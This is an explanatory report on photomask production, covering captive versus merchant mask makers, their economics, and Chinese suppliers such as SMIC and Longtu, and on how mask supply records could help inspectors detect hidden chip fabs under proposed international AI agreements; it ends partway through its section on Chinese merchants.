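# Captive and merchant photomask makers and what each means for verifying AI chip treaties

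## Photomasks, hidden chip factories and treaty verification

A photomask, or mask, is a plate that carries the pattern of one layer of a computer chip. Chip factories, known as fabs, project that pattern with light onto a silicon wafer, the thin disc on which they build many chips at once. Some chipmakers make their own masks, and others buy them from a specialist. This choice is ordinarily a matter of cost and convenience, but it would also matter under an international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI). Proposals for such agreements depend on tracking AI chips from the moment of manufacture, and a state that built a secret fab would still need to make or buy masks before it could print any chips.

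### What a mask does

A photomask is a square quartz plate six inches on a side and about a quarter of an inch thick, according to a June 2026 Intel fact sheet. In deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV), the older way of printing fine patterns, light passes through the clear parts of the mask and the opaque parts block it. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) is newer and prints finer patterns, using masks that reflect the light.

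A chip is a stack of layers, with transistors at the bottom and many levels of wiring above. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, exposes the film using a mask, and etches or adds material where the pattern allows. Each layer has its own pattern and so needs its own mask. All the masks for one chip design make up a mask set, and mask makers usually sell them as a set, according to the annual report (*Form 10-K*) of Photronics, a large American mask company, for the year to October 2025.

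The number of masks in a set depends on the node and the light used for printing. A node is the label for a chipmaking generation, such as 28nm or 7nm, and a smaller number means a finer process. Below a certain size, DUV light cannot print a dense layer in one exposure, so the fab splits the pattern across several masks and exposes the layer several times. EUV light removes much of the need for this technique, called multi-patterning.

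| Process | Lithography | Masks in a set | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | DUV | under 60, perhaps 40 to 50 | extrapolated from 16nm |
| 16nm | DUV | about 60 | AnandTech |
| 7nm | DUV | 90 to 95 | AnandTech |
| 5nm | DUV and EUV | 75 to 80 | AnandTech |
| Leading edge, 2026 | DUV and EUV | 100 or more | Intel |

The middle rows come from AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, which gives outside estimates for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most of the world's AI chips. They look about right. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, used TSMC's own conference paper to estimate around 75 masks for the 5nm process. Both sources estimate that the same process would have needed more than 100 masks without EUV. TSMC disclosed more than ten EUV layers, and if each replaces four DUV masks, the set shrinks by at least thirty. The 28nm row is the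 weakest, since it only extrapolates the trend back from 16nm. Intel's figure is higher than the one for 5nm, probably because its fact sheet covers processes down to 1.4nm, several generations later, where the number of EUV layers also grows.

For a verifier, the comparison between EUV and DUV light matters more than any single number, because a hidden fab would have trouble getting an EUV machine. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Without EUV, the fab would need more masks for a chip of the same density, and the extra masks would be for the critical layers, which have the finest patterns and need the masks that are hardest to make.

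### Why a set lasts

A mask is a master copy that can be reused for many wafers. According to AnandTech, a DUV machine processes roughly 300 wafers an hour and an EUV machine 175. At full speed, a single DUV mask could print its layer on some 7,000 wafers in a day. Masks wear, and fabs eventually have to repair or replace them, but this happens over months and years of production, whereas fabs need new wafers every hour. AnandTech's *TSMC Manufacturing Update* reported in 2021 that EUV masks had so far worn out noticeably sooner than DUV masks, though TSMC expected them to catch up that year.

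So the demand for masks follows the number of chip designs and has little to do with the number of chips. Photronics' *Form 10-K* says nearly the same, but adds that manufacturers also order masks when they expand production, since a second line making the same chip needs its own masks. In the spring quarter of 2026, fabs were so busy that customers put off releasing new designs, and Photronics (2026) reported revenue of $209.9 million, down 6.7% from the quarter before. This is weak evidence, because management also blamed memory shortages and geopolitics, and the company sells masks for display screens as well as chips. Still, if mask orders tracked chip output, revenue would probably not have fallen while fabs ran near capacity.

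The cost of mask sets also gives chipmakers a reason to spread each set over as many wafers as they can. *Photomasks*, a set of university lecture slides by Baas, quotes 2016 figures from the chief technology officer of the chip designer AMD: about $2 million for a 28nm mask set, $4 million at 14 or 16nm, and $8 million to $10 million at 7nm. SemiAnalysis' *the dark side of the semiconductor* adds that set costs have risen much faster than wafer prices.

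Very few masks would flow into a hidden fab. A hundred plates without their carrying cases would make a stack about two feet high, and a fab that kept to one design might not need another full set for a long time. Watching for bulk shipments would therefore be useless, and a verifier would have to rely on item accounting, which means checking numbered objects one by one against records. However, a fab that makes a thousand copies of an AI chip needs as many different masks as a fab that makes a million. A violator can reduce its power use and chemical deliveries by keeping production small, but it still has to get the whole set of masks.

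### How a mask is made

Mask making starts with data preparation, in which the mask maker converts the customer's circuit design into instructions for the machine that will draw it. At such small dimensions, light blurs corners and shifts edges, so during the conversion software alters the shapes on the mask to make the pattern printed on the wafer match the design. This technique is called optical proximity correction. By the end of data preparation, the mask maker has a full drawing of every layer it will produce.

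Next, the mask maker puts a mask blank, a coated plate with no pattern, into a mask writer, which draws the pattern with a laser for coarse layers or an electron beam for fine ones. The electron beam works in a high vacuum under computer control. A single beam would take far too long to write an advanced mask, so the newest machines use several hundred thousand parallel beams, each switched on and off separately, to write a mask in a few hours, according to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*.

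A chemical developer washes away part of the film on the blank, following the lines the writer exposed, and etching then cuts the pattern into the coating underneath.

The remaining steps remove or prevent defects, which matter more on a mask than on a wafer because a mask defect repeats in every exposure the fab makes with it, while a wafer defect spoils one chip. The mask maker inspects the mask against the customer's design data, repairs any defects, cleans it, and, if the customer requires one, fits a pellicle, a thin transparent film that protects the pattern from dust. It then inspects the mask a final time and ships it. These steps take place in clean rooms with tight control of temperature, humidity and particles. Customers sometimes require the first few layers within 24 hours of sending the data. Photronics' *Form 10-K* gives the usual time from order to shipment as one day to three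 weeks, though some chip masks take two or three months.

A captive mask shop belongs to a chipmaker and works mainly for that company's own fabs, as Intel's does. A merchant mask maker, such as Photronics, sells to many chipmakers and chip designers. The categories overlap somewhat, since captive shops occasionally sell to outsiders and most have business ties with merchants. For a verifier, the main difference is that merchant sales leave orders, invoices and shipping records at both companies, whereas a captive shop can hand its masks to a fab in the same company, or on the same site, without a sale.

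### Why an AI agreement would watch chip production

Most proposals for verifiable limits on AI focus on hardware, because developers of the most capable models need thousands of specialised chips running for months, and chips are easier to track than ideas. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that states describe their declared uses of AI chips accurately, and that there are no undeclared uses, including in hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

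Ruling out hidden chips is the harder part of verification. One approach is to search for the buildings that house them, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that verifiers can rely much on this, because AI chips look like any other computers from a distance and a determined state could hide them among ordinary ones. The two think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. For smaller sites, they prefer tracking the chips from the factory, because fewer than twenty facilities fabricate the newest ones.

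That makes the fab the first entry in the register, and all later counts depend on it. If someone diverts chips from a monitored fab, the count at the next checkpoint comes up short. A hidden fab is one that makes controlled chips but that its state has never declared. Its chips were never counted, so diverting them causes no shortfall.

The hidden fab would not have to be large either. The most detailed draft treaty so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. No government has adopted it. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By the draft's calculations, a thousand chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor,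 would reach that limit in about twelve days. Sixteen would take two years, and the draft sets its threshold for compulsory monitoring at that number of chips.

### What the proposals provide for fabs

Article VI of the draft charges the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, with coordinating the monitoring of "AI chip production facilities and key inputs to chip production". Its stated aims are to track every new AI chip immediately, until it is installed in a declared data center, and to prevent "unmonitored supply chains" from forming. Monitoring starts with fabrication and also covers high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips depend on), logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. It applies to plants that could make AI chips as well as those that do.

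Where monitoring is not feasible or not in place, AI chip production has to stop until the inspectorate is satisfied. Inspectors oversee any closure or change of use at a monitored plant. The article also lets the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, cap yearly output so that no state can stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

Under the transfer rules, member states may normally sell AI chips to each other, with tracking. Each transfer of equipment for making AI chips needs the consensus of the Council, on the reasoning that a chip is useful for a few years and a factory for much longer. Sales of AI chips or the equipment for making them to non-members face a presumption of denial. Members may freely trade non-AI chips and the equipment for making them.

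Other articles apply to undeclared fabs. Article X allows up to twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours of the Council's call. The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto one on its own soil. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run independent verification, including satellite and signals intelligence, and by protecting whistleblowers, expressly including suppliers.

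Scher and Thiergart offer a catalogue of mechanisms instead of treaty text, and several of them concern production:

- a registry in which key parts of the supply chain list their facilities with a central verifier;
- chain-of-custody records, in which firms document each transfer and storage of components;
- tracking of materials and parts by intelligence agencies and an international body, from raw inputs to EUV machines;
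- inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, to catch unauthorised production;
- export controls that members apply jointly;
- intelligence work to find the construction or operation of unregistered plants.

Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections and intelligence work as highly feasible within a year. They give tracking materials and parts a medium rating and a timeline of one to three years, partly because they are unsure that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth following. They say secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and they think rules backed by whistleblower programs might be enough to expose one. Scher and colleagues also call the supply chain hard to replicate in secret, but note that China has an emerging domestic one. These judgments rest on how few firms can do each step today, and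 Scher and Thiergart warn that theirs could prove wrong if highly capable AI helped someone find another way to make chips.

### Where masks would fit

Neither the draft agreement nor any of Scher and Thiergart's mechanisms for chip production mentions photomasks. Applying either to masks is an inference, though the wording allows it. A mask is plainly an input to chip production, and a secret source of masks would be part of an unmonitored supply chain. Mask writers fit less clearly, because the draft defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment "used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips", and a mask writer makes masks. The definition leaves the full list to an annex, so negotiators could settle this by naming masks, blanks and writers there.

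There is a decent case for doing so. The doubt about raw materials, that they are not specific to AI, applies much less to masks, because each mask carries the pattern of a particular design. An inspector who can compare a mask set with its design can, in principle, tell whether it belongs to an AI processor or a phone chip. The draft's technical threshold would also leave most of the mask trade unaffected. It counts a chip as advanced at 28nm and below, the same line that Photronics' *Form 10-K* uses to separate "high-end" chip masks from "mainstream" ones, and most of the designs that fabs make in volume are on the mainstream side.

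A photomask's pattern shows what chip it is for, but customers give mask makers their patterns in confidence. Blank plates look the same whatever chip they are meant for, and under Article VI masks for ordinary chips would presumably move freely between members. A mask regime would therefore need either trustworthy declarations of what each mask set is for or a way to check patterns without exposing trade secrets.

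If negotiators solved this, a hidden fab could still get masks in two ways. An existing mask maker, merchant or captive, could supply them, either knowingly or because it was deceived about where they were going. The evidence would then be at a known facility, in records of what the shop wrote and where each plate went. Those records would have to predate the agreement's entry into force, since a fab could have bought its masks early. Alternatively, the fab could make its own masks. Inspectors would then find no evidence at declared shops, but the violator would have to equip, staff and conceal a mask shop as well as a fab. How far a verifier can rely on the mask trade to expose a hidden fab depends on whether inspectors can stop existing mask makers from supplying it and on how visible a secret mask shop would be.

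## Why some chipmakers make their own masks and others buy them

A verifier has to know who makes masks for whom before judging whether an existing mask maker could secretly supply a hidden fab. Public sources give only part of the answer. The verifier can start with the fab's owner, since a chipmaker with its own mask shop may advertise it to customers, as Intel does with its fact sheet. Merchant mask makers disclose less. Photronics' annual report lists its factories by country but identifies its three largest customers only as A, B and C. Trade journalists sometimes report who has placed an order with whom, mostly citing unnamed people in the industry.

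An inspector with access to company files could do much better, because chipmakers test a mask supplier before they rely on it. Photronics says it generally goes through a "qualification and correlation process" with each customer before becoming an approved supplier. Tekscend Photomask's *有価証券報告書* (2026), the annual securities report of the largest merchant, states that customers normally have to approve the main machines, such as mask writers and inspection tools, before they place an order. Customers often approve each factory separately, because two machines of the same model can behave slightly differently. A fab's approval files should therefore name every shop that could be making its masks, and often the individual machine.

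Mask shops should hold the matching half of these records. A shop secretly serving a hidden fab would probably have had to make test masks, wait for the fab to print with them, and adjust its machines based on the results. That work would use blanks and machine time that the shop could not easily attribute to a known customer.

When a fab's files aren't available, the type of chip it makes is a fair guide to whether it buys its masks. A fab that uses EUV or makes memory chips probably gets at least its hardest masks from a shop its owner controls. A fab that makes older logic chips, which process data instead of storing it, is more likely to buy its masks. The reasons are mostly economic.

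### Reasons to own a mask shop

One reason some chipmakers make their own masks is that they get them sooner by handling everything in-house. The data for an advanced mask set are so large and complex that passing them to another company is difficult, according to Chappell, a trade journalist who interviewed mask makers and their suppliers in 2013, when the largest chipmakers were expanding their own mask shops.

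A chipmaker can also test its masks fully by printing wafers with them, which a merchant cannot do because it has no fab. Amitabh Sabharwal of Applied Materials, which sells etching machines to mask shops, told Chappell that this was "a huge capability that captives have". If a test wafer shows a fault, the chipmaker can correct the mask and print again without involving anyone else. The interview is thirteen years old, and Applied Materials gains when chipmakers equip their own shops, but the advantage remains because merchants still do not run fabs.

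Testing matters most while a process is still changing. Optical proximity correction depends on how a particular fab's machines and chemicals behave, so engineers who adjust the process may have to adjust the masks as well. Leading-edge chipmakers therefore have good reason to develop the two together. For example, *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target* (Huang, 2026) reports that TSMC and ASML announced in September 2026 that they wanted to replace the six-inch mask with a twelve-inch one for High-NA EUV, a new generation of EUV machines that resolve finer patterns. TSMC intends to bring High-NA into volume production from 2030, set up a pilot line for the larger masks and begin qualifying it by 2031, and have everything ready by 2033. A merchant would have little reason to invest in a new plate size before a large chipmaker had committed to it.

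Some chipmakers also make their own masks to protect secrets, because a mask set reveals a chip's design and a good deal about the process that makes it. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, reported in May 2025 that Samsung had traditionally made its own memory masks to prevent technology leaks. *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says* (Wang, 2026) describes the same reluctance to outsource among memory makers in general.

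Memory makers produce a larger share of their own masks than logic makers do. Secrecy and the size of the memory companies probably explain more of this than economies of scale, the reason Tekscend Photomask gives. Tekscend points out that memory companies produce the same chip in very large lots, but a company with few designs needs few different masks, which is a reason to buy them. The difference matters for AI because anyone building AI chips needs masks for the high-bandwidth memory as well as the processor, and these chips often come from different companies that get their masks in different ways.

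### Reasons to buy

A mask line is expensive, and most chipmakers could not keep one busy. Chappell reports that a 45nm line cost between $200 million and $500 million in 2013. At about $2 million for a 28nm mask set, even the cheapest of those lines cost as much as a hundred sets. A chipmaker releasing ten designs a year would need a decade to recover the price of the machines, even before staff, blanks and repairs. A line that could handle 28nm would cost more still.

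Spending continues after the line is running. Photronics expects capital expenditure of about $330 million in its 2026 fiscal year. Tekscend Photomask's *2026年3月期 通期 決算説明会* (2026), a results briefing for investors, reports capital expenditure of 33.2 billion yen for the year to March 2026. That is about $220 million, or a quarter of the company's sales. Merchants can spread these sums over hundreds of customers.

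Merchants also cope better with uneven demand. Mask orders come in bursts, and Tekscend says a factory that relies on one customer, or even on one region's customers, cannot run at full capacity all the time. Tekscend therefore moves work among its factories in Asia, North America and Europe, and is automating these transfers so that they run like a single plant. A small chipmaker with one mask shop would have idle machines in some months and a backlog in others.

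Tekscend says that buying every mask from outside has become an established model for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, has moved towards this model. In 2013, Chappell counted it among the companies large enough to justify a captive shop. In 2019 Tekscend, then called Toppan Photomasks, bought the equipment of GlobalFoundries' in-house mask line, moved it to Round Rock in Texas and used it to supply GlobalFoundries' American fabs as a merchant supplier.

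These calculations assume that the owner wants a return on its money. A state hiding a fab might accept a mask shop that stood idle for most of the year, so economics alone cannot rule out a hidden mask shop. The calculations do explain why a legitimate company with one or two fabs seldom builds its own mask shop, and why a small chipmaker ordering mask writers would deserve closer scrutiny.

### How the balance has shifted

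Mask production has shifted back and forth between captive and merchant makers. For a time, chipmakers closed or sold their mask shops. Photronics says this was because the machines became more complex and expensive, and many chipmakers did not have enough work to fill them. Then some captive shops began to invest faster than the merchants, because their owners needed masks for the next node on schedule, and captive production regained the majority of the market by revenue. More recently, Photronics has seen work moving towards the merchants again.

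Captive shops' share of the photomask market rose from 31% in 2003 to 53% in 2014 and 56% in 2015, according to a release from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. SEMI's *Renaissance in the Photomask Market?* (2019) gives 65% for 2017 and 64% for 2018, when the whole market was worth $4.0 billion. SEMI attributed the merchants' one-point gain in 2018 to the growing share of masks finer than 45nm in their sales.

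These percentages measure revenue, and a mask for a critical layer costs far more than one for a coarse layer. Captive shops concentrate on the expensive masks, so merchants probably account for a larger share of masks than of revenue. Exchange rates also affect the percentages. SEMI attributed part of the captive gain up to 2015 to a weak yen, which reduced the dollar value of Japanese merchants' sales. The percentages also depend on the values assigned to captive masks, which are never sold.

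The 2018 share is out of date, and SEMI sells newer figures. Its *Photomask Market Characterization Report* (2026), updated in August, costs non-members $2,500 and includes suppliers' market shares, a list of the suppliers SEMI contacted and a table of their strategic relationships. An inspectorate could easily afford the report and use the list as a reasonable first draft of a register of mask shops. The list could be incomplete, though, because SEMI gathers its data by sending suppliers a questionnaire and modelling demand, and a shop that wanted to stay hidden would not have to reply.

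### The main makers outside China

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all run captive mask shops that work at the finest nodes. Intel's covers nodes from 32nm to 1.4nm, including masks for High-NA EUV. According to SEMI, Samsung was the first to put EUV into production, in 2018, and TSMC followed in 2019. Merchants have been slower to reach volume production of EUV masks, so Samsung and TSMC probably made most of theirs themselves.

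Photronics, Tekscend and Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), a Japanese printing company, were the three large merchant mask makers in 2013, and all are still in the business. Photronics has three factories in Taiwan, three in the United States, two in China, two in Europe and one in South Korea. Some of them make masks for display screens. Photronics sells chip masks at 28nm and below, and it does research, mainly in Boise, Idaho, on masks for 7nm and finer, including EUV masks. It has also bought a multi-beam mask writer.

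Tekscend has five factories in Asia, one in the United States and two in Europe. The Singapore factory has so far only prepared data for the other plants and is due to start making masks in 2027. Tekscend has multi-beam writers at Asaka in Japan and Dresden in Germany and has begun producing EUV masks with them. It is developing 2nm EUV masks with IBM, so a mask maker and a process developer can cooperate closely without having the same owner. Its share of the merchant market in 2024 was 37.8% according to its securities report and 38.9% according to its investor briefing, though both cite the same SEMI study.

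Photronics names DNP as a competitor, but only outside Taiwan and China. The two companies jointly own a mask maker in the Chinese city of Xiamen, so an inspector would have to ask both of them who controls its records.

A hidden fab would probably have no EUV machines, so the merchants' slower start on EUV masks would matter little. The fab would need the finest DUV masks, which large merchants can make or are working on. Inspectors therefore cannot assume that only captive shops have the skill and leave merchants out.

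### Outsourcing in 2025 and 2026

Photronics and Tekscend report that chipmakers with their own mask shops are outsourcing more work. By Tekscend's estimate, merchant sales grew from $1.2 billion in 2016 to $2.1 billion in 2024 and will reach $3.4 billion in 2030. This growth alone does not show that merchants are gaining share, because the rest of the market has been growing too.

Tekscend's sales are not strong evidence of a shift to outsourcing either. They rose 10.9% in dollars in the year to March 2026, but SEMI (2026) reports strong double-digit growth in 2025 for lithography materials, a category that includes masks and light-sensitive chemicals. Tekscend, the largest merchant, may therefore have done no better than the market. Tekscend Photomask's *2027年3月期 第1四半期 決算説明会* (2026), the briefing for April to June 2026, still describes outsourcing as a continuing trend, yet dollar sales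 were only 2.7% higher than a year earlier, and the company admitted trouble winning work from some large customers. Photronics and Tekscend also both have an incentive to tell shareholders that the trend is real.

Samsung's decision is the clearest evidence of how an individual chipmaker chooses between making and buying masks. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Outsources Photomasks for the First Time* (2025), citing the Korean outlet The Elec, reports that Samsung ordered masks for memory production from PKL, Photronics' Korean subsidiary, in September 2025 and was evaluating Tekscend as a second supplier. The order covered only masks for older types of DUV light, which print coarser patterns, and Samsung considered the risk of a technology leak small.

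Samsung could still make these masks more cheaply itself, but it paid extra to free its own shop for EUV masks and the finest DUV ones, which suggests that it was short of capacity. The number of masks per chip had also been rising. TrendForce reports that a DRAM chip, the most common kind of working memory, once needed 30 to 40 masks and that advanced ones now use more than 60. South Korea's merchant mask makers were already running at over 90% of capacity, with full order books, so smaller foundries could find it harder to get masks.

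The AI boom has since increased the pressure. Tekscend says memory makers began running short of in-house capacity in the six months from October 2025 and outsourcing more as a result. In November 2026, Wang reported that chipmakers were keeping their most advanced EUV masks in-house and sending out more of the conventional ones. Tekscend expects captive shops to start outsourcing ordinary EUV masks once they turn to High-NA.

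That is a seller's forecast, but Tekscend is investing in line with it. Its American factory is due to begin making advanced masks in late 2027. Tekscend Photomask's *テクセンドフォトマスク、韓国・利川市と投資業務支援協約（MOU）を締結* (2026) sets out plans for a third plant in Icheon, South Korea, with volume production of masks for 14nm and below starting in 2028 or 2029.

If chipmakers outsourced more mask making, two companies would hold records of more of the mask trade, which would help a verifier. But merchants would also have more machines, in more places, that could make masks at the nodes a hidden fab would want. An inspectorate that listed the capable shops in 2026 would have to revise its list before the end of the decade.

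### One fab, several suppliers

Public evidence does not settle whether chipmakers that outsource some of their masks split the set for a single chip between their own mask shops and outside suppliers. EUV masks are a small part of a 5nm set, so a chipmaker that made only those itself could buy most of the masks for its most advanced chips from an outside supplier.

Tekscend Photomask gives a reason to doubt that chipmakers often split a mask set between their own shops and outside suppliers. It says that chipmakers who buy masks normally order the whole set from one supplier, because the layers have to line up on the wafer and each mask shop's plates have small quirks. The Samsung order was for masks with coarse patterns, which could have been the easy layers of a modern chip or complete sets for older ones. But Chappell's sources in 2013 described captive shops as a way to supply critical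 layers in particular, and noted that even leading-edge chips consist mostly of non-critical layers. Most likely, chipmakers do both, and split sets more often when their own shops are full.

An inspector at a shop that made only the masks for a chip's coarse layers would learn much less about the chip than one who saw the complete set, and a violator could exploit that by spreading orders across several shops. To check for this, inspectors could ask the fab for a complete list of the masks for each product, including who made each one, and compare it with each maker's own records. If the fab is hidden, inspectors would instead have to ask every mask shop where the rest of each partial set came from.

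A fab may also have several suppliers of the same kind of mask. Most of Photronics' customers use more than one mask maker. Franklin Kalk, then chief technology officer of Toppan Photomasks, told Chappell that even chipmakers with captive shops wanted an outside supplier for busy periods and in case a disaster closed their own. He called this the earthquake strategy. The strategy works only if the merchant can make critical layers, so a chipmaker that looks self-sufficient may have an approved outside source that it rarely uses. Inspectors should count approved suppliers as well as active ones.

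Captive shops occasionally sell masks to outsiders. Intel's is a borderline case. LaPedus reports in *Intel Expands Photomask Operations* that it mainly serves Intel's own needs but also makes masks for Intel's foundry unit, which manufactures chips for outside customers. Some of the patterns in such a shop therefore belong to other companies, and an inspector could ask those companies to confirm what they ordered.

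### Ownership and location

A captive mask shop can supply fabs in other states and countries. Intel's two mask sites, in Santa Clara, California (dating from 1986) and Hillsboro, Oregon (dating from 2014), together support its fabs in Oregon, Arizona, Ireland and Israel. Intel is expanding the Santa Clara site, which will eventually make leading-edge EUV masks.

Of the four places where Intel has fabs, only Oregon also has one of its two mask sites. Masks for Arizona must be shipped from another state, and masks for Ireland and Israel must be shipped from another country. Shipments abroad need customs papers even within one company, so there are records of this captive supply outside Intel. In Oregon, a mask can reach a fab with no customs papers and perhaps no outside carrier, so Intel's own records may be the only evidence of the transfer.

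A verifier can infer little about who owns a mask shop from its distance to a fab. A suspected fab with no mask shop nearby could still belong to a company that has one on another continent. A captive shop may also send masks to distant or undeclared fabs, so inspectors there need a destination for each plate and a matching receipt from the fab.

Merchants such as Tekscend also shift orders between their factories, so a chipmaker can order masks in one country and receive them from another. The company that took the order may be in a state that has joined an agreement while the mask writer is in one that has not. A register of mask shops should therefore record where each mask is written and who sold it.

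The Advanced Mask Technology Center, a mask maker in Dresden, fits neither category because Tekscend and GlobalFoundries each own half of it. In 2024 it unveiled what Tekscend Photomask's *Newsroom* calls Europe's first multi-beam mask writer. GlobalFoundries also buys masks from a merchant in the United States, so whether it counts as a captive or a merchant customer depends on the site.

The word "captive" describes only who owns a mask shop, not where the shop is, whose designs pass through it or whether the owner's fabs also buy masks elsewhere. Inspectors should therefore ask about the mask supply of each fab and each product separately. The arrangement also affects what an outsider could see without entering the buildings.

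| Arrangement | Example | What an outsider can see | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captive shop near the fab | Intel in Oregon | Deliveries of blanks and machines to the shop | Transfers of finished masks, which only the owner records |
| Captive shop in another country | Intel's fabs in Ireland and Israel | Customs and freight papers | Which chip each mask is for |
| Captive shop that also serves outside designers | Intel's foundry business | The designers' own orders and data | Masks for the owner's own chips |
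| Captive shop plus merchants | Samsung's memory chips | Orders and invoices for the outsourced masks | Masks made in-house, including the most advanced |
| Mask shop with two owners | Tekscend and GlobalFoundries in Dresden | The accounts of both owners | Masks that go to an owner's own fab |
| One merchant supplies everything | Foundries with no mask shop | Approvals, orders, invoices and shipments at two companies | False statements about the end use |
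| Several merchants | Most Photronics customers | The same records, spread over several companies | The complete set, if the customer divides it |

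## Who makes masks for China's chip factories

Outside China, most ways of supplying masks leave records with a second company or a second government. Verification is harder in China because one state could direct the mask shop, the fab and the chip designer together. China has fabs that make 7nm-class chips, a large captive mask shop, and several merchants trying to reach finer nodes. Company filings show fairly well what most of the merchants can make, but they show much less about masks for the most advanced chips, so a verifier has to rely on inference there.

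### SMIC's mask shop

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the largest Chinese foundry, runs its own mask shop. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) lists photomask manufacturing, alongside design services, among the supporting services it offers customers. The description does not specify a process node. SMIC's Chinese-language half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), repeats the description almost word for word.

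The missing node means little, because SMIC also lists seven research projects in the half-year report, the finest at 28nm, although it had been selling 7nm-class chips for years. SMIC says it has applied to withhold some information as trade secrets. A listed company can follow the disclosure rules and still omit the information an inspector most wants.

SMIC disclosed more in 2020, in the prospectus for its Shanghai share listing, *招股意向书* (2020). It called its mask facility the largest and most advanced in mainland China and gave its range as 350nm to 14nm. At the time, 14nm was also the finest process SMIC had in volume production, and it was introducing the next generation to customers. SMIC's directors were legally liable for the prospectus's accuracy, so it is good evidence that the facility could make 14nm masks in 2020.

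The same shop very likely makes 7nm-class masks now, though this is an inference. SMIC has been selling 7nm-class chips, so someone must have made the masks for them. The usual account in the Chinese mask trade is that SMIC makes most of its masks below 28nm itself, as TSMC, Samsung and Intel do. Foreign suppliers are less likely because SMIC has since 2020 been on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. SMIC could still have bought masks for some of the easier layers elsewhere.

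SMIC's mask shop has relied on foreign equipment. According to an undated trade notice in Silicon Semiconductor, SMIC bought machines from the German company Carl Zeiss to verify, repair and measure masks. The notice is probably old, since it describes China's chip market as still emerging. A verifier could seek outside evidence from Zeiss, which should know what it delivered and whether it still services the machines.

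SMIC's accounts give a rough ceiling on how many advanced mask sets it sells. In 2019 it earned 714.6 million yuan from masks, 3.3% of its main business revenue. In the first half of 2026, its revenue from everything except wafers, including masks, was about 2.2 billion yuan, or roughly $300 million. AMD's technology chief quoted $8 million to $10 million for a 7nm set in 2016, and at that price the whole sum would buy 30 to 40 sets. The real number is surely much smaller, because most of SMIC's customers order older nodes. Invoices would not include any masks that SMIC makes for its own process development and doesn't bill, so an inspector would also need the mask shop's production records. Even with those masks included, there should be few enough advanced sets to track individually.

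### What N+3 asks of a mask shop

The best public evidence about SMIC's newest process, N+3, comes from a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that Huawei designed and SMIC made. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut the chip open and measured the structures inside. STEEL is the teardown laboratory of SemiAnalysis. N+3 is the third generation of SMIC's 7nm-class process and uses only deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. It fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6 process, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

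To do this, SMIC prints widely spaced lines and then multiplies them. It prints the lines with one mask, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the original lines, leaving two lines of film for each line printed. Repeating the process gives four. According to the laboratory's reconstruction, the fins of N+3's transistors, about 32nm apart, start as lines printed 128nm apart. The lowest wiring layer, with wires 32.5nm apart, also appears to need quadrupling, and the next two layers doubling. SMIC then needs more masks to cut the lines wherever the circuit requires a gap.

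Fourfold patterning therefore does not require four equally difficult masks. DUV machines shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size on the mask, so lines 128nm apart on the wafer are about half a micron apart on the mask. Drawing them is not exceptionally hard, but placing them accurately is harder because the cuts and the lines come from different masks and have to meet within a few nanometres. STEEL Team and colleagues conclude that N+3 needs more masks than a process with EUV and is more sensitive to misalignment between them, but they give no count. AnandTech estimated that TSMC's 7nm process, which also used only DUV, needed 90 to 95 masks. N+3's lowest wiring layer is tighter, so around a hundred masks is a reasonable guess.

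Controls on EUV machines and EUV masks would not stop a hidden fab from copying N+3, because N+3 uses neither. The gap between a 28nm mask shop and a 7nm-class one is also smaller than it looks from the node names. A 28nm chip already has layers close to the limit of what DUV can print in a single exposure, and no mask for N+3 can have a much finer repeating pattern than that. To make 7nm-class masks, a shop that makes good masks for 28nm critical layers mainly needs more accurate pattern placement, better inspection and a great deal of practice with the fab. A register of shops that could serve a hidden fab should therefore start at 28nm, the same threshold the draft treaty uses to define an advanced chip.

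SMIC's next manufacturing processes would need more masks. In the laboratory's sketch of a possible N+4, one or two more wiring layers would move to the fourfold method, with less room for error at each step.

### The Chinese merchants

Chinese mask companies have lately been raising money on the stock market, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange makes them answer detailed questions first. Their replies are better evidence than the claims about process nodes that circulate on investor forums, because a company has to state what it already sells. But a company raising money to build a 28nm line has reason to stress how few rivals it has and to play down the technical risk.

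Shenzhen Longtu Photomask makes only chip masks. It ships 90nm masks in volume and has sent 65nm samples to customers for testing, according to its *审核问询函的回复* (2026), a reply to the stock exchange in May 2026. It wants to build a line for 40nm to 28nm masks at a total cost of about 1.95 billion yuan, according to its *募集说明书* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale.

Longtu earns little from phase-shift masks, which chipmakers need for critical layers below about 130nm. At those sizes, light from neighbouring openings in an ordinary mask interferes and blurs the image. A phase-shift mask has an extra layer that lets a little light through with its wave reversed, which sharpens the edges. Making one takes two rounds of writing and etching. In 2025 Longtu earned about 244 million yuan from ordinary masks and only 2 million from phase-shift masks, many of which customers were still testing.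 At 28nm and below, some critical layers need another type of mask with a thinner light-blocking film, which Longtu does not sell.

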